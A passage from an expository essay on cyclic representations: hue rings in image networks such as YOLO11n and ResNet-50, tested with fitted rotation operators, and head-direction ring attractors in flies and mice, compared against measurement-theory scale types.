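Sun also rendered six simple shapes in 72 hues, 5 degrees apart. As the hue goes once around the color wheel, each coordinate of the activation rises and falls. One can split this signal into *harmonics*, which are waves with one, two, three or more cycles per turn. In an early layer of YOLO11n, a small object detector, the first two harmonics accounted for 84 to 88% of the variation. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their share fell from 93% in the first layer measured to 65% in the last.

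The first harmonic goes around once per turn and keeps the hues in cyclic order. The second goes around twice, so it puts opposite hues in the same place. As on the number helix, the distances that result need not grow with separation. If Eₖ is the share of the variation in harmonic k, the average squared distance between hues that are d degrees apart is proportional to

Σ Eₖ(1 − cos kd).

For the star, E₁ is 0.385 and E₂ is 0.481, so the first two harmonics contribute 1.35 to the separation between hues 90 degrees apart but only 0.77 at 180 degrees. The higher harmonics can add at most 0.27 at 180 degrees, so opposite hues are closer together on average than hues a quarter of a turn apart. This doesn't rule out a step operator, which can turn each harmonic by its own angle.

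The planes of the first two harmonics were almost the same for all six shapes, with an alignment of at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect, though the strength of the harmonics varied from shape to shape. This alignment was not guaranteed, because each shape could have had a ring in a different part of the space. The shared planes make it possible for an operator fitted to triangles to work on hexagons.

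### Predicting and composing turns

The easiest task was to predict the activations at other hues from the activation at one fixed hue. Operators with three or four harmonics did this with a relative squared error of 0.17 to 0.40%. For pentagons and hexagons, which Sun had left out of the fit, their predictions were 6.7 to 16.6 times closer to the real activations than the unchanged activation was.

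When starting from states that were not in the fit, the best single operator did worse than no change at the five layers tested. A set of nine operators worked better, each fitted to a 40-degree segment of the wheel and selected by reading the current hue from the activation. This method did 1.6 to 15.9 times better than no change, and after a full turn the activation returned to within 0.4% of its starting point. But nine operators amount to a coarse lookup table instead of one step operator, so these results weaken the evidence for equal steps.

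To test composition in a small image network, Sun fixed the total turn at 90 degrees and reached it in different ways. A score of 1 means the later layers respond exactly as they do to the recoloured picture, and 0 means the operator does no better than making no change.

| Steps | Linear operator | Linear operator with a trained correction |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.285 | 0.511 |
| 45° + 45° | 0.237 | 0.472 |
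| 30° + 60° | 0.249 | 0.488 |
| 60° + 30° | 0.245 | 0.484 |
| 22.5° four times | 0.253 | 0.451 |
| 22.5° once, as a control | 0.131 | 0.207 |

The order of the steps made almost no difference, and several steps worked nearly as well as one, so the operators compose well. But they are inaccurate, since even the best one removed only about half of the error. In larger networks tested on photographs, the linear operator became less effective with depth. In ResNet-50, its score for a 90-degree turn fell from 0.60 to 0.10.

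Sun proved a limit on how fast such errors can build up. If one step has an error of at most ε, and the true turn stretches distances by at most a factor L, then n steps have an error of at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

When L is 1, the errors add. The bound depends on the largest stretch, which could be greater than the typical stretch of 1.02 to 1.06 in ResNet-50's outputs. If the largest stretch were 1.06, the error of four steps would be at most about 4.4ε.

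### Random operators and untrained networks

Sun also tested a random rotation of the whole activation space, which was not fitted to any data. A common geometric score measures how far an operator moves an activation in the direction of the true change. On this score, the random rotation beat every fitted operator in 15 of 42 combinations of layer and transformation. The transformations included blurring as well as changes of hue. But in all 42 combinations, the rotation left the network's output further from the correct one than leaving the activations unchanged would have. In an object detector, the random rotation produced no correct boxes, while a fitted operator scored 0.965 out of 1.

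Random rotations probably score high because, in a space with many dimensions, they turn an activation almost perpendicular to the original. If the original and correct activations have the same length, moving away from the original in this way already counts as half of the required movement. A fitted operator that scores below a half then does worse than a random one. Anyone who used only this score to check a step operator could accept one that ruins the network's behaviour.

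Much of the ring also exists before training. In an untrained copy of YOLO11n, the first two harmonics accounted for 97.6% of the variation, compared with 86.8% in the same layer after training. The same two harmonics account for 95% of the variation in the input picture's average red, green and blue values. A probe tested on new shapes and hues had a median error of 1.5 degrees in the untrained network and 6.9 degrees in the trained one. Sun concludes that the structure comes largely from the input and the network's architecture, and that training reorganises it. The layer still preserves relations among hues, just as the ring of months preserves the calendar even though that ring comes from patterns in text. But the hue ring is not evidence that the network learned a scale for hue because its task required one.

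Sun also trained a small network to place the hue on two circles using only the detector's activations. Its median error was 3.4 degrees on new shapes and 8.0 degrees on parts of photographs with one clear hue. Errors were largest for colours close to grey, which has no hue. The even spacing comes from the training target, as it did with the circular probe for months.

### The compass of a fly

Many animals have neurons that track which way they are facing. In mammals, each *head-direction cell* fires most when the head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is. The standard explanation is a *ring attractor*, a network in which cells with similar preferred directions excite each other and inhibit the rest. Activity settles into a single bump, which moves around the ring as the animal turns.

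In fruit flies, these cells physically form a ring, in a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) recorded them in flies flying with their heads fixed in place, surrounded by a screen that turned as they steered. The bump of activity followed the fly's heading relative to the scene and persisted when the screen went dark.

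They then used light to activate cells at another position on the ring. A new bump formed there as the old one faded. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) explains that the ring cannot represent north and southwest at the same time. When the light went off, the artificial bump settled at its natural size, then stayed where it was for several seconds or drifted slowly to neighbouring positions. If the cells were merely competing to be the most active, the bump should sometimes have jumped to distant positions.

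This is more direct than the steering experiments on weekdays, because the circuit maintained the new state after the researchers stopped intervening. The network can therefore hold states between the original positions. A small number of cells is enough. Kim and colleagues divided the ring into 16 regions of 22.5 degrees, and the bump was about 90 degrees wide, so its centre can shift slightly when the balance of activity among about four regions changes. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) examines how so few neurons can store a continuous value.

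The experiment provides less evidence that turns add up. In darkness, the bump seldom followed the flying flies' turns, perhaps because the tether deprived the flies of normal feedback from the organs that sense rotation. In walking flies, the same cells track heading even in darkness (Turner-Evans et al., 2017). A fly in the dark has to rely on its own movements, so the bump must combine each turn with the previous heading. The artificial bumps had no significant effect on the fly's behaviour in most tests, so they show how the circuit maintains a heading but not that the fly uses it to steer.

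### A ring found without labels

Mammals' head-direction cells are not laid out in a ring, so neuroscientists looked for the ring in the cells' activity. They used recordings from the thalamus of foraging mice, without using the direction the mice were facing. They represented the activity in each tenth of a second as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Then they drew a ball around every point and enlarged all the balls together. As the balls merged, one hole stayed open over a wide range of ball sizes, which is what a ring produces.

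They fitted a closed curve to the points and assigned angles by length, so that a tenth of the curve counted as 36 degrees. They then compared these angles with the direction of the mouse's head. After they chose a starting point and a direction around the ring, the two matched closely, so equal arcs on the ring correspond to equal turns of the head. Unlike the circular probes, the curve was fitted without using the true angles, so the match could have failed. The metric also has a justification, because the researchers took square roots of the firing rates, which makes the noise similar at low and high rates.

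In one mouse, position on the ring explained about 94% of the shared variation among the neurons, compared with about 75% for the measured head angle. The ring position apparently follows the mouse's own estimate of its heading, including any errors.

The ring was almost unchanged in REM sleep, when no sensory information about direction arrives. The position on the ring drifted in small random steps, spreading by roughly 60 degrees in one second. In the sleeping mice, it covered all angles about equally often, and the size of the steps did not depend on the angle. If the ring had a few preferred states, as the weekday ring seems to, activity should have moved quickly towards them and stayed there.

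*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* (2019) also found a ring in waking and REM sleep without using labels. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* (2024) found one in another brain region, the postsubiculum. Each cell's preferred direction there was the same whether the researchers calculated it from the mouse's real heading or from its position on the ring.

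### A zero that drifts

In the head-direction system, the brain itself can change the starting point of the scale. In *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023) recorded up to 255 cells at once in mice on a platform inside a circular screen. They removed the main landmark, a white stripe on the screen, for two minutes, then showed it again 90 degrees from its old position.

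Researchers inferred the mouse's internal heading from its neurons and subtracted it from the mouse's actual heading. This offset drifted in the dark. When the stripe returned, the internal heading rotated towards the new reference direction through every intermediate angle, without a second bump of activity forming.

Suppose a mouse's ring is at 0 degrees when the mouse faces north, and after some drift it is at 40 degrees for the same heading. If the mouse then turns east, the ring should move from 40 to 130 degrees. The starting point has changed, but the turn is still 90 degrees. Drift is evidence for an interval scale only if it preserves these differences. If the ring stretched unevenly as it drifted, only the cyclic order of headings would remain.

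The differences do seem to be preserved. The activity still formed a single bump, which suggests that the cells shifted together. During the first dark period, the offset varied around its starting value without drifting consistently in one direction, even though the mice were moving freely. The activity must therefore have represented the size of their turns roughly correctly, though smells may have helped to correct errors.

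The zero is not completely arbitrary, because the mice remembered earlier ones. In the dark, the internal heading tended to drift back towards its original alignment, more strongly after 20 seconds with the shifted stripe than after two minutes. Ajabi and colleagues attribute this to learned connections between the cells and landmarks. Equal turns can also fail to shift the internal heading by equal amounts when an animal's senses conflict. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (2026), a review, notes that a fly's bump may follow a turn only partly, or jump, when what the fly sees doesn't match its own movement.

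| Test | Hue in image networks | Heading in flies | Heading in mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic order | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal arcs | partly; one operator works from a fixed hue but not from new starting states | not tested in these experiments | yes, without labels |
| Composition of turns | yes, but with inaccurate operators | yes when walking, seldom in tethered flight in the dark | approximately, with drift in the dark |
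| Occupied intermediate values | yes, every 5 degrees | yes | yes, awake and in REM sleep |
| Zero drifts while differences stay | not tested; a trained network's state for red is fixed | the bump drifts, but nobody tested differences afterwards | yes, approximately |

For hue, the geometry supports cyclic order and comes close to a cyclic interval scale in early layers. The interventions support approximate composition, but they do not establish that one step operator is accurate for every starting hue. For heading in mice, the geometry supports a cyclic interval scale, and the experiments that moved the landmark support the claim that the scale's zero is arbitrary. The interventions on flies' neurons support a continuous cyclic order but do not test whether its steps are equal. Sun's search for a homomorphism between turns of hue and operators is close to measurement theory, but the conclusions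 about scale types, for both hue and heading, come from applying that theory to the results.
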